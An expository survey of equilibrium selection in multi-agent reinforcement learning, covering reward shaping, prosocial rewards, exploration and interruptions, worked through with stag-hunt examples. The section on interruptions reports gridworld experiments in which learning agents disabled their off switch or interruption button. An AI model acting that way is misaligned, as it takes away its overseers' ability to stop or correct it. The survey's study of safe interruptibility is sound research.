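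Most learners choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state. Adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't affect the comparison, so the two learners behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to many learners by adding the other agents' actions and rewards to the record of experience, leaving the rest of the argument unchanged.

For a single learner in a fixed environment, a starting belief affects only how soon the learner finds the best strategy, because Q-learning is guaranteed to converge from any starting values. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and a bad one slows it down. There is no such guarantee when several learners train together. Devlin and Kudenko argue that shaping even one learner's rewards changes what it tries and therefore what the others experience, so the group may settle on a different equilibrium.

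### Two hunters with different starting values

In the stag hunt, a starting value can decide the outcome. Suppose two hunters always choose the action with the higher Q-value and have a learning rate of 0.1.

If both learners start with estimates of 5 for stag and 3 for hare, they hunt stag and get 4. Their estimates for stag fall to 4.9, then 4.81, and approach 4, staying above hare's 3. If they start with 2 for stag and 3 for hare, they hunt hare, get the 3 they expected, and never learn that they would now get 4 for hunting stag. The payoffs and the learning rule are the same in both cases. Starting estimates for stag of 3.01 and 2.99 would lead to the same two outcomes.

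If only one hunter starts with the high value for stag, it hunts stag alone and gets nothing, so its estimate falls from 5 to 4.5, 4.05, 3.65, 3.28 and then 2.95. After the fifth failure it switches to hare too.

To favour stag in this way, a designer needs a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. The stag hunt has only one state, so a potential over states alone adds the same reward, γΦ − Φ, whichever animal the hunter chooses, and the equivalent change in starting values raises those of stag and hare equally. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes action-dependent potentials as equivalent to setting each action's initial Q-value.

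Raising both values can still have an effect. Suppose a potential of 10 turns starting values of 2 and 3 into 12 and 13. Both are far above any payoff in the game, so a hunter's estimate for an action falls each time it takes that action, and the hunters end up trying both. Two identical hunters switch to stag in the same round, succeed, and eventually settle there. If their estimates drift apart, they will sometimes try stag in different rounds, and those attempts will fail.

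### A coordination game with helpful and misleading potentials

Devlin and Kudenko tested shaping in a small game with several states. The first player chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9 whatever happens next, and a risky one. On the risky branch each player chooses a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game has a safe equilibrium and two better ones, matching on a and matching on b. The risky branch is the better choice only if the players match more than 95% of the time.

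Pairs of Q-learners played this game for 100,000 episodes, with 100 repetitions of each condition. A helpful potential rose from 5 at the start to 10 on the risky branch and 15 after a match. A misleading potential was 15 after a mismatch instead.

| Extra reward | Where the learners settled |
|---|---|
| None | A best equilibrium 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | A best equilibrium 100% of the time |
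| Misleading potential | A best equilibrium 0% of the time; the safe equilibrium instead |
| Bonus without the potential form | Mismatching, which was not an equilibrium of the original game |

The misleading potential encouraged mismatches, but the learners didn't settle on them, because they lost the bonus at the next step. The potential still did lasting harm, because early mismatches make the risky branch look bad to the first player, who then has little reason to return to it. The learners settled on the safe equilibrium after about 10,000 episodes, whereas unshaped learners took about 29,000 to settle.

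In the last condition, the learners received a bonus of 10 for entering the risky branch and another 30 for mismatching, and they kept both. A mismatch lost them 10 in the original game, but the bonuses raised its total to 30, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe branch. The learners adopted mismatching.

The proof rules out this last failure, but learners can still end at the worst of the existing equilibria. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) note this in *Coordinating the Crowd* before turning to rewards that move the equilibria themselves. The helpful potential succeeded every time partly because its designers knew which state was best. After 2,000 episodes, learners with this potential were already more likely to play a best equilibrium than unshaped learners ever became.

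### One shaped learner leading another

A designer often controls only one of the learners. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) shaped the rewards of only one of two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. Both learners could see the previous round's moves, so the game had four states and a potential over states could have an effect.

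To choose the potential, Babes and colleagues checked all 16 fixed rules that depend only on the previous round. Three of them are best replies to themselves after every history. Of these, Pavlov yields the highest reward. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The potential of each state was the future reward that two Pavlov players would get from it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no exploration, the potential is 30 after matching moves, because both players then cooperate forever. It is 28 after differing moves, because both players defect for one round before they start cooperating.

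The experiment consisted of 1,000 matches of 40,000 rounds, with payoffs averaged over the last 5,000 rounds. Against an ordinary Q-learner, shaped and unshaped learners had almost the same median payoff, 2.79 and 2.78. At the 25th percentile, however, the shaped learner got 2.25 and the unshaped one 1.51. Shaping therefore mainly made bad outcomes less common, but didn't eliminate them. A fixed tit-for-tat player, which copies its opponent's last move, led the Q-learner more reliably and got about 2.93.

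The shaped learner did better than tit-for-tat against an opponent that always cooperated. Shaping had given it a starting belief that it could still abandon, so it could learn to exploit that opponent. It earned nearly 4 points a round, while tit-for-tat kept cooperating and earned 3.

The result depends on how fast each side learns. Babes and colleagues gave the shaped learner a learning rate of 0.01 and its opponent 0.02, and they warn that the shaped learner becomes a follower if the opponent learns too slowly. A stag hunt helps explain why. One hunter initially values stag at 5 and never explores. Its partner initially values stag at 2.9 and hare at 3, has a learning rate of 0.1, and tries stag in 5% of rounds. A single success would raise the partner's estimate for stag to 3.01, so it would then prefer stag. If the first hunter also has a learning rate of 0.1, it switches to hare after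 five failures, and the chance that the partner tries stag in time is 23%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first hunter switches after 51 failures, and the chance is 93%.

### Concern for the partner's reward

Another approach is to reward a learner for its partner's success. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the reward

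(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1/2 it weighs its own reward and its partner's equally. Their formula puts the threshold at 3/4 × (1 − α) in the running stag hunt, so an agent with α = 1/2 prefers stag once it expects its partner to hunt stag more than 37.5% of the time. Hunting stag alone now counts as 1.5 instead of 0, because the partner still gets 3 from its hare, and hunting hare while the partner hunts stag counts as 1.5 instead of 3, because the partner gets nothing.

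Against a partner who chooses at random, stag is then worth 2.75 and hare 2.25. This removes the cause of relative overgeneralisation for that agent. The partner's threshold is still 3/4, but the first agent now hunts stag more and more often. Once both hunt stag reliably, the designer could set α back to zero without changing their behaviour.

The extra reward depends on the other agent's payoff, so this is not potential-based shaping and can change the game's equilibria. Garrido-Merchán shows that if each player in a prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt, making both hunters equally prosocial moves the threshold between the two equilibria but removes neither. Hare remains an equilibrium because a hunter who switched to stag alone would lower the shared reward from 3 to 1.5.

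In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments with two-player stag hunts, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, and it raised that agent's own payoff too. In larger groups, the effect depended on who played with whom. With five agents in a star, where four play only with the one in the centre, a prosocial centre greatly improved the group's chance of reaching the better equilibrium. When everyone played with everyone else, one prosocial agent had little effect. The payoffs in the report's running stag hunt example suggest that this is because a stag-hunting centre is its neighbours' only partner in the star, but only one of each agent's four partners in the full network, far below the three in four needed to make hunting stag worthwhile.

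Coordination stayed poor in a "weak-link" game even when all five agents were prosocial. In this game, each agent chooses how much effort to make, and the lowest effort determines everyone's reward. Making only one agent prosocial helped little in a grid version of the stag hunt where the stag chases the nearest agent. The agent being chased usually ran into the stag by accident while its partner was elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away. Making both agents prosocial gave the partner a reason to come and help.

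Prosociality can also hurt the agent that has it. A selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a stag hunt the prosocial agent may keep hunting stag alone if its partner doesn't adapt. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that rewards that depend on other agents are noisier, which can slow learning.

### Optimistic and lenient learners

Starting values have less influence as experience accumulates, which is why the lone optimistic hunter stopped hunting stag after five rounds. A designer can make optimism last by building it into the update rule. The lenient learners described earlier, which value stag by the better of two attempts, have a threshold of 1/2 for as long as they use that rule.

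An optimistic learner could use a learning rate of λ when a reward is better than expected and a smaller rate μ when it is worse. When its estimate for hunting stag is 3, a successful hunt adds λ to the estimate and a failed one subtracts 3μ. These balance when the share of successes is 3μ/(λ + 3μ). This share is the usual 3/4 when the rates are equal, 1/2 when μ is a third of λ, and 23% when μ is a tenth of λ. With λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, a hunter that starts with an estimate of 5 persists through 51 failures but still learns quickly from a success.

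However, such learners misjudge partners who really are unreliable. If a partner hunts stag 30% of the time and never changes, the learner that counts bad news a tenth as much as good news will keep hunting stag and average 1.2 a round, instead of the 3 it would get from hunting hare. A high starting value causes the same mistake only temporarily. An optimistic update rule is therefore better suited to partners that are also learning, and it works best if they are optimistic too.

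### Changing potentials and neural networks

The proofs above assume a fixed potential, and the equivalence with starting values also assumes a table with one Q-value for each state and action. Recent systems often have neither, because they estimate values with neural networks and revise the extra reward during training.

A changing potential can still preserve equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the shaping rewards cancel as long as each step subtracts the potential that a state had when the learner arrived there. But as Müller and Kudenko note, shaping with a changing potential is not equivalent to setting starting values, so it can keep steering learners long after the start. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict even in the standard case.

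Bahrpeyma reviews the limits of these guarantees. The proofs of invariance compare the values of strategies but don't show which strategy a learner will find. They also don't cover neural networks that learn from stored experience, as many systems do. If a program updates one of the two potentials in a stored step but not the other, the terms no longer cancel. If it updates both, each version of the reward is safe on its own, but the target the network learns from keeps changing.

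Müller and Kudenko found that a learner's starting Q-values can greatly affect how well it learns from shaped rewards, even though they don't change the best strategy. They trained a learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as its potential, which should be the best guidance possible. It learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. Starting values are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential instead. This makes the learner more or less optimistic about all actions at once, and it improved learning in neural networks too.

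Several new systems produce the shaping reward automatically. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the proof that potentials leave the equilibria unchanged, but the proof doesn't show which equilibrium its agents will reach. *MARS-RA* (2026) builds potentials from estimates of each agent's contribution and revises them during training. It cites a 2015 result that designers can safely turn any reward into a changing potential. According to Bahrpeyma, later work showed that the 2015 method can change the best strategy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. Bahrpeyma also warns that arbitrary extra rewards for individual agents may stabilise undesirable conventions.

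In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) replace the original reward with one learned by a neural network, which is trained to rank pairs of recorded episodes as the original reward would. They prove that the equilibria stay the same if the two rankings agree exactly and nothing in the environment is random, though in practice the training only encourages agreement and doesn't guarantee it.

A learned reward can steer learners toward one equilibrium even if it ranks every outcome correctly. In the stag hunt, rewards of 4 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for a failed hunt rank the outcomes in the same order as 4, 3 and 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are still equilibria. But a player now does better hunting stag if the other player is more than 25% likely to do so, where the threshold was 75% before. Rewards of 4, 3.9 and 0 also keep the order, but raise the threshold to 97.5%. Shaping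 with a potential over states can't move the threshold, because it leaves the differences in return between actions unchanged.

Abboud and Gal tested their method on groups of 8 to 32 agents that had to reach a series of goals on a crowded grid without blocking one another. When the original reward arrived only every 20 steps, the learned reward generally led to better results than either no shaping or a hand-designed potential based on distance, especially in the larger groups. It gave no advantage when the original reward was frequent.

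When the agents explored too little, though, they settled into moving back and forth, which earned a small reward every other step. Most of their episodes then followed this pattern, so the network had little else to learn from, and the reward it learned reinforced the behavior. Abboud and Gal broke this cycle by making the agents explore more.

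## Interruptions during training

A supervisor can also change what learners learn by interrupting them, without changing their rewards, starting values or learning rules. An interruption temporarily replaces a learner's chosen action with one imposed from outside, as when an operator stops a robot that is about to hit something. The operator usually wants only to prevent an accident, but the learner's partners adapt to what the learner did and can't tell that it had chosen something else.

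Suppose two Q-learners in the stag hunt each intend to hunt stag in 85% of rounds. Without intervention, hunting stag earns each of them 3.4 on average and hunting hare earns 3, so both move towards hunting stag all the time. If an operator makes each of them hunt hare in 15% of rounds, picked at random and separately for each learner, each sees its partner hunt stag in only 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of rounds. That is below the 3/4 threshold, so stag earns 2.89 on average against hare's 3, and both move towards hunting hare.

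The outcome depends on when the overrides stop. If p is the share of rounds in which the hunters intend stag, the overrides cut stag's payoff from 4p to 3.4p. Under the replicator equation, p then falls from 85% to 75% in about 2.8 units of time. The hunters recover and end at stag if the operator stops before that, but if the operator stops later, they go on to hare even without further overrides. Hunters who had intended stag in 90% of rounds would have kept hunting stag under the same overrides, because the share needed to sustain stag rises only to 88%. If the operator overrides each hunter more than a quarter of the time, even hunters who always intend stag give it up.

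### Safe interruptibility for one learner

Researchers first studied interruptions of a single learner. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, even though the human only meant to keep it dry.

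Their framework has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a policy the learner follows while interrupted, and a probability θ that it obeys an interruption. θ starts below 1, because a learner that always obeyed might never explore enough, and rises towards 1 over time. The learner should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It is safely interruptible if, for any rule and interruption policy, some such schedule for θ lets its own policy become optimal for the task without interruptions.

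Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough. Its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, regardless of which action the learner takes there. Sarsa, a related method, uses the Q-value of the next action taken, even if that action was forced, so it learns to avoid states that lead to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa's update draw the next action from the learner's own uninterrupted policy.

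Experiments with single learners mostly agree with this theory. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two reinforcement learners that use neural networks on a grid where an operator stopped the agent half the time unless it first pressed a button to disable the interruption. A2C, which learns about the policy it is following, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, but only after the experimenters changed its code to record the action the override imposed instead of the one the agent proposed.

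Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that ignoring overrides has a drawback. They also tested agents on a grid with a flask of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic. The Q-learner that left its off switch alone drank the whisky, because it valued each state as if it could always carry out its best plan. Standard Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

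### Why the guarantee fails with several learners

Both hunters in the 85% example use Q-learning, so each is safely interruptible on its own. This keeps a hunter from learning about its own interruptions, but the hunter still experiences its partner's interruptions as failed hunts.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close because he fears a collision. Bob's car gets a small penalty for following closely but a larger gain from not being slowed, so it learns to tailgate. Adam can still take control of his own car, but he no longer dares to, even if there is snow ahead. A malicious Adam could time his interruptions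 to teach Bob's car something dangerous.

The single-learner definition also asks whether a learner reaches its optimal policy, but in a game that policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask that interruptions preserve the learning process, whatever outcome it leads to. They call this dynamic safe interruptibility, and it has two conditions:

1. For some schedule of θ that rises to 1, the learners still try every action in every state infinitely often.
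2. Given all the learners' current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible next Q-value does not depend on θ.

In symbols, the second condition for learner i is

P(Qᵢ,ₜ₊₁ | Q₁,ₜ, …, Qₘ,ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qᵢ,ₜ₊₁ | Q₁,ₜ, …, Qₘ,ₜ, sₜ, aₜ),

where m is the number of learners. The action aₜ is whatever the learner records, which may be everyone's actions or only its own.

Under the first condition, it can take a long time before learners reliably obey interruptions. In one schedule that satisfies it, each learner explores with probability 1/log t after t steps and obeys an interruption with probability 1 − 1/log t. After a million steps, a learner would still ignore about 7% of interruptions. This schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every learner at every step, and El Mhamdi and colleagues expect faster schedules to work in practice.

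To meet the second condition, they introduce neutral learning rules. A rule is neutral if its update doesn't use θ and if, given the state, all learners' actions and the Q-values, nothing else in the recorded experience depends on θ. Q-learning is neutral, and so is the repaired version of Sarsa. The original Sarsa is not, because it records the next action, which may be forced.

### Learners that see everyone's actions

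A neutral rule suffices for joint-action learners if they explore enough. These learners observe what every player did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. In the stag hunt, the estimates are the game's payoffs. Overrides change how often a learner sees each combination but not the reward for it, so the estimates stay correct.

Even with correct estimates, the hunter has to guess its partner's choice before deciding what to hunt. If it guesses by counting past choices, it expects stag 72.25% of the time and hunts hare, as before. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the second condition should then cover everything a learner's choice depends on, not only its Q-values.

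In the published version, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest choosing actions by minimax, which means taking the action whose worst possible result is best. Interruptions can't influence that choice. But the worst result of hunting stag is 0 and the worst result of hunting hare is 3, so minimax hunters always choose hare and never reach the better equilibrium, in which both hunt stag.

### Learners that see only their own actions

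El Mhamdi and colleagues prove with a counterexample that a neutral rule is not enough for independent learners, which record only their own action and reward. They say the counterexample is based on Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, although it has only two actions and no penalty.

Two Q-learners, a and b, each choose 0 or 1, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. When interrupted, a must play 0 and b must play 1. Suppose b currently prefers 1 and explores at rate ε, picking an action at random when it does. If a plays 0, it is rewarded only if b also plays 0, which requires that b escapes interruption, explores and happens to pick 0. The probability of this is

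(1 − θ) × ε/2.

With ε = 0.1, it is 5% without interruptions, 2.5% at θ = 0.5 and 0.5% at θ = 0.9. So what agent a learns about action 0 depends on θ, which violates the second condition.

If θ stays above 1/2, each learner comes to prefer the action that its partner is forced to take, so a prefers 1 and b prefers 0. When the interruptions stop, both act on these preferences and their actions again fail to match, at least until they relearn. The proof covers only a single update, but El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that interrupted learners are not guaranteed to end in equilibrium play, which Claus and Boutilier's uninterrupted learners reached.

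### How interruptions can still favour one equilibrium

Interruptions may lead even learners that meet both conditions to a different equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that interruptions make learners update some Q-values more often than others, especially when the interruptions push them towards particular states. Where there are several equilibria, this can bias the Q-values towards one of them. The second condition doesn't prevent this because it covers only what a learner takes from each experience, not how often it has that experience.

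The stag hunt shows this most clearly if the operator always overrides both hunters in the same round. A hunter that is hunting stag then never meets an overridden partner, and hare yields 3 whatever the partner does, so what a hunter learns from a given action doesn't depend on θ. Suppose both hunters start with estimates of 2.5 for stag and 2 for hare, have a learning rate of 0.1 and choose the action with the higher estimate. Without interruptions, they hunt stag, get 4 and keep hunting stag. If the operator makes both hunt hare in the first seven rounds, their estimates for hare rise to 2.52. They then choose hare themselves, and its estimates approach 3 while those for stag stay at 2.5. Rare exploration wouldn't return them to stag, because a hunter that tries stag alone gets nothing.

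The timing of overrides matters more than their number. If the hunters first complete four stag hunts undisturbed, their estimates for stag reach 3.02. No number of shared overrides can then make them prefer hare, because their estimates for hare never rise above 3.

### Dropping interrupted rounds

In El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy for independent learners, every learner receives a signal after each round showing whether anyone was interrupted, and learns nothing from the round if so. The researchers prove that independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then satisfy both conditions.

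In the 85% example, the remedy works. Neither hunter is overridden in 72.25% of rounds, which is the same figure as before by coincidence. In those rounds, each hunter sees its partner hunt stag 85% of the time, so stag is worth 3.4 again and both hunters move towards it. However, the remedy discards more than a quarter of the data, and this share grows with the size of the group. If the operator overrides each learner independently in 15% of rounds, ten learners keep 20% of their rounds and twenty keep 4%.

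The signal can miss some overrides, but it must catch more of them the closer the learners are to the threshold. If hunters intend stag 85% of the time, stag is still the better choice when the signal catches only a quarter of their partner's overrides, as long as the misses are random. If they intend stag 80% of the time, the signal must catch about 62% of overrides, and at 76% it must catch about 92%.

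An interruption signal is more dangerous when it depends on how the round turned out. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that deleting every record of reaching some state would make a learner believe the state is unreachable, and Orseau and Armstrong give a similar warning about removing interrupted histories. Suppose two hunters each intend stag 70% of the time, with no overrides, and a faulty log marks half of the failed stag hunts as interrupted. After the marked hunts are deleted, 82% of the remaining stag hunts succeed. Stag then seems to be worth 3.29 instead of 2.8, so hunters who would have settled on hare move to stag.

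The proof also requires interruptions to be independent of what the learner was about to do, but that is often why real operators step in. If hunters intend to hunt stag in 85% of rounds and an operator blocks half of those attempts, then out of 100 rounds they hunt stag in 42.5 and choose hare in 15. Dropping the blocked rounds leaves a stag share of 74%, just below the threshold, and the hunters still drift to hare.

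Deletion also does not undo the physical effects of an override. In a game with several states, an override may leave both hunters in a field full of hares, and the next round they learn from starts there. The bias from visiting some states more often can therefore remain after deletion, although it disappears in the one-state example with seven early overrides.

### Tests with several learners

El Mhamdi and colleagues report no experiments. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, asked for some and called the deletion of interrupted rounds too strong. The theory also covers only learners that keep a table of Q-values. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work and suspect that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push it into.

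Few later experiments fill this gap. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a human overrode a deep learner's dangerous moves in Atari games for four hours, then a trained program took over. When the dangers were simple to recognise, the overrides prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. But there was only one learner, so no partner could adapt to the overrides.

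The closest multi-agent test uses overrides to steer learners towards hunting stag. In the running example, suppose two hunters each intend to hunt stag 70% of the time, and an operator forces each to hunt stag in a random 20% of rounds. Each then sees the other hunt stag 76% of the time. Both move towards stag, and the operator can stop once they intend to hunt it more than 75% of the time.

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave deep learners a "shield", a set of rules that makes unwanted actions less likely or prevents them. In a two-player stag hunt, unshielded learners settled on hare and got about 2 per round, while learners whose shield forbade hare got 5. This result is weak evidence about learning, since the shielded agents could only choose stag.

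A five-agent version on a grid is more informative, because Chatterji and Acar shielded only some of the agents. The more agents they shielded, the more stags the group caught. The effect was strongest when all five agents shared one neural network, in which case shielding two was enough for a marked improvement. However, the shields also added a training signal, which reached the unshielded agents through the shared network, so the improvement can't be credited to the overridden actions alone. The main results also don't show whether the new convention lasts after the shields are removed.

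Evidence on language models is less direct. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents built on six language models by changing the user's request partway through a task. The agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. These interruptions came after training and changed the instructions of a single agent, with no other learner present to draw conclusions from them.

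## Exploration and learning rates

Overrides disrupt a convention because a hunter's partner sees a different action from the one the hunter chose. A learner's own exploration has the same effect without an operator.

Suppose a partner intends to hunt stag but explores at rate ε, picking stag or hare with equal probability when it explores. Half of those random picks are stag, so it hunts stag with probability 1 − ε/2. This probability is above the 3/4 threshold only when ε is below 1/2. When ε is above 1/2, hare is the better reply even to a partner that always intends to hunt stag.

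When two Q-learners have settled on stag with ε = 0.1, each sees its partner hunt stag 95% of the time, so stag is worth 3.8. If someone raises ε to 0.6, that share drops to 70% and stag is worth only 2.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average estimate for stag falls below hare's 3 after 16 more stag hunts, or about 23 rounds, and both learners then switch to hare. They stay on hare even if ε returns to 0.1, an effect called hysteresis, because each now hunts stag in only 5% of rounds, which makes stag worth 0.2.

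One hunter alone can cause the collapse. If it explores more than half the time, its partner switches to hunting hare, and then the first hunter has no reason to hunt stag either.

Exploration does not undermine the hare convention as it can the stag convention. Partners that intend hare hunt stag with probability ε/2, which never exceeds 1/2, so hare is the better reply at every exploration rate. Training commonly starts with a lot of exploration and reduces it later, but at ε = 1, even hunters that start with an estimate of 5 for stag lose their preference for it after about 11 stag hunts. A designer who relies on optimistic starting values should therefore keep exploration low from the beginning.

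### Quantal response equilibria

Uniform exploration tries the other action at the same rate no matter how much worse it is. Many learners instead choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/δ), where Q is the action's estimated value and δ sets the amount of exploration. When δ is close to 0, they nearly always take the action with the highest Q, and when it is large, they choose almost at random.

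Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analysed a continuous version of this method called smooth Q-learning. If two hunters both hunt stag with probability p, it gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[4p − 3 − δ ln(p/(1 − p))].

This is the replicator equation with an extra term that pushes p towards 1/2. The points where learning stops are quantal response equilibria, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. At such a point, each player's probability of choosing action i is

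xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/δ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/δ),

where rᵢ is the action's expected payoff given the other players' equally noisy choices. As δ approaches 0, these points approach Nash equilibria. For the stag hunt, the condition reduces to ln(p/(1 − p)) = (4p − 3)/δ, which has these solutions:

| δ | Stag share at the stag equilibrium | Threshold | Stag share at the hare equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | over 99.9% | 78% | almost 0% |
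| 0.20 | 99% | 83% | almost 0% |
| 0.27 | 95% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 0.30 | none | none | almost 0% |
| 1.00 | none | none | 6% |
| 2.00 | none | none | 28% |

As δ rises, the stag equilibrium and the threshold move towards each other. They meet at δ ≈ 0.28 and both vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation). The hunters then move to the one remaining equilibrium, and when δ falls again, they follow that equilibrium down to hare.

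The hunters still hunt stag more than 92% of the time just before the collapse, so their behaviour gives little sign that it is coming. Uniform explorers can drop to 75% before they collapse. The difference comes from feedback. When a partner becomes less reliable, the advantage of stag shrinks, so a smooth Q-learner explores more and becomes less reliable itself.

Leonardos and Piliouras proved that smooth Q-learning converges to quantal response equilibria in a class of games that includes every two-player, two-action coordination game. They also bounded each learner's total regret (how far it falls short of its best fixed strategy in hindsight) in a version of the game that rewards exploration. But in a stag hunt, the regret bound doesn't favour stag, because hare is also the best reply to a partner hunting hare.

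### When exploring helps and when it hurts

A temporary rise in exploration can raise or lower the players' final payoffs by any factor. Leonardos and Piliouras proved this by constructing pairs of games. In one example, both players get 200 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 199 and the other gets 0. A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than 2/3 of the time. If the players settle on A and then explore heavily for a while, they end up at B, and their payoff drops from 200 to 2.

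If the player who chooses A alone gets 1.5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1/3, and the same burst of exploration moves players from B to A, raising their payoff from 2 to 200.

Heavy exploration makes both players choose almost at random. As exploration fades, they move to the equilibrium whose basin contains the even mixture. In a symmetric two-action game, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the other one pays more. Heavy exploration therefore moves hunters from stag to hare, but it would move them from hare to stag if a lone stag hunter got 2.5 instead of 0. Stag would then be the better reply to a partner who chose it more than 1/3 of the time, and hunters who intended hare would choose stag that often if they explored more than 2/3 of the time.

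In the stag hunt, no equilibrium has a stag share between 1/2 and 3/4 at any level of exploration. If a smooth Q-learner at equilibrium hunts stag more than half the time, stag must be the better choice, so its partner must hunt stag more than 3/4 of the time. The same reasoning applied to the partner puts the first hunter above 3/4 too. Once the equilibria above 3/4 have vanished, gradually lowering exploration again therefore leads only to hare.

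The outcome is harder to predict when the two players' thresholds lie on opposite sides of 1/2. This can happen in the "battle of the sexes", a game in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. When the thresholds are split this way, the two groups of equilibria connect, and the result depends on when and how strongly each player explores.

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) gives an example. Two players get 10 and 2 respectively if both choose A, 5 and 4 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. They start near B, with δ = 1 for the first player and 2 for the second. Raising the first player's δ until only one equilibrium is left and then restoring it moves the pair to A. Solving the equations shows that a rise from 1 to a little over 1.5 is enough. The move raises the first player's average payoff from 4.2 to 7.3 and lowers the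 second player's from 3.3 to 1.5, so one player can gain and leave the other worse off by exploring for a time.

Leonardos and Piliouras tested two exploration schedules in simulations. One, called explore-then-exploit, starts high and falls steadily to zero. The other starts low, peaks halfway through and then falls to zero. In a stag hunt with a threshold of 0.6, learners ended up choosing hare under every combination of these schedules, wherever they started. In the battle of the sexes, changing only one player's schedule could change the outcome.

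They also ran a game with ten actions per player, in which the best outcome scored 10. They started the learners near each of the 100 possible pairs of actions. When both players' exploration rose to a high peak, every run ended at 10. When one player explored less, every run ended at about 9.6, including those that started near the best outcome.

In these ten-action runs, the starting point had no lasting influence. This is a risk for the methods in earlier sections, because a high starting value or a few converted hunters can steer a population only while its current state still affects where it ends up. A later burst of exploration can erase the effect of these interventions.

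### How the list of actions affects selection

If learners begin by choosing at random and exploration then falls smoothly, they follow a single path of quantal response equilibria. Economists use the end of this path to predict which equilibrium people will play. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) notes that in two-action games with two strict equilibria, the path ends at the risk-dominant one.

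However, the prediction depends on how the modeller lists the actions. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) illustrates this with a coordination game in which one player has two identical outside options.

The same thing can happen in the stag hunt. If a program lists two interchangeable ways of hunting hare and one of hunting stag, a partner that intends stag but explores uniformly hunts stag with probability 1 − 2ε/3, so the stag convention fails at ε = 3/8 instead of 1/2. If it lists four interchangeable ways of hunting stag and one of hunting hare, a completely random partner hunts stag 80% of the time. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 3.2, and heavy exploration leads to stag even though the payoffs of the game are the same.

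### Changing payoffs and restoring them

Changing the game itself can also cause hysteresis. In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) studied players whose choices satisfy the quantal response formula. For such players, multiplying every payoff by a factor has the same effect as dividing the exploration parameter δ by that factor. A proportional tax, which shrinks every payoff by the same factor, therefore acts like extra exploration.

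In the stag hunt, a 30% tax on all payoffs leaves the Nash equilibria and the 3/4 threshold unchanged. But for hunters with δ = 0.2, the tax has the same effect as raising δ to 0.286, which eliminates the stag equilibrium. The hunters switch to hare and stay there after the tax ends. Temporarily scaling down rewards during training could cause the same shift by accident.

Wolpert and colleagues were more interested in using the effect to escape a bad equilibrium. They found games in which slowly imposing a separate tax on each player, and then slowly removing both taxes, leaves both players better off. Along some paths of tax changes, every small change raises both players' expected payoffs, so both would have reason to agree to it. Along another, one player loses at first and might demand compensation, which both players could repay at the end.

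These are calculations about idealised players. Wolpert and colleagues assume that taxes change slowly enough for play to stay at an equilibrium, and that players coordinate on the better continuation when there is more than one. When they compared ways of choosing the path, letting each player adjust their own rate independently always did worse than having the players bargain or having a regulator choose.

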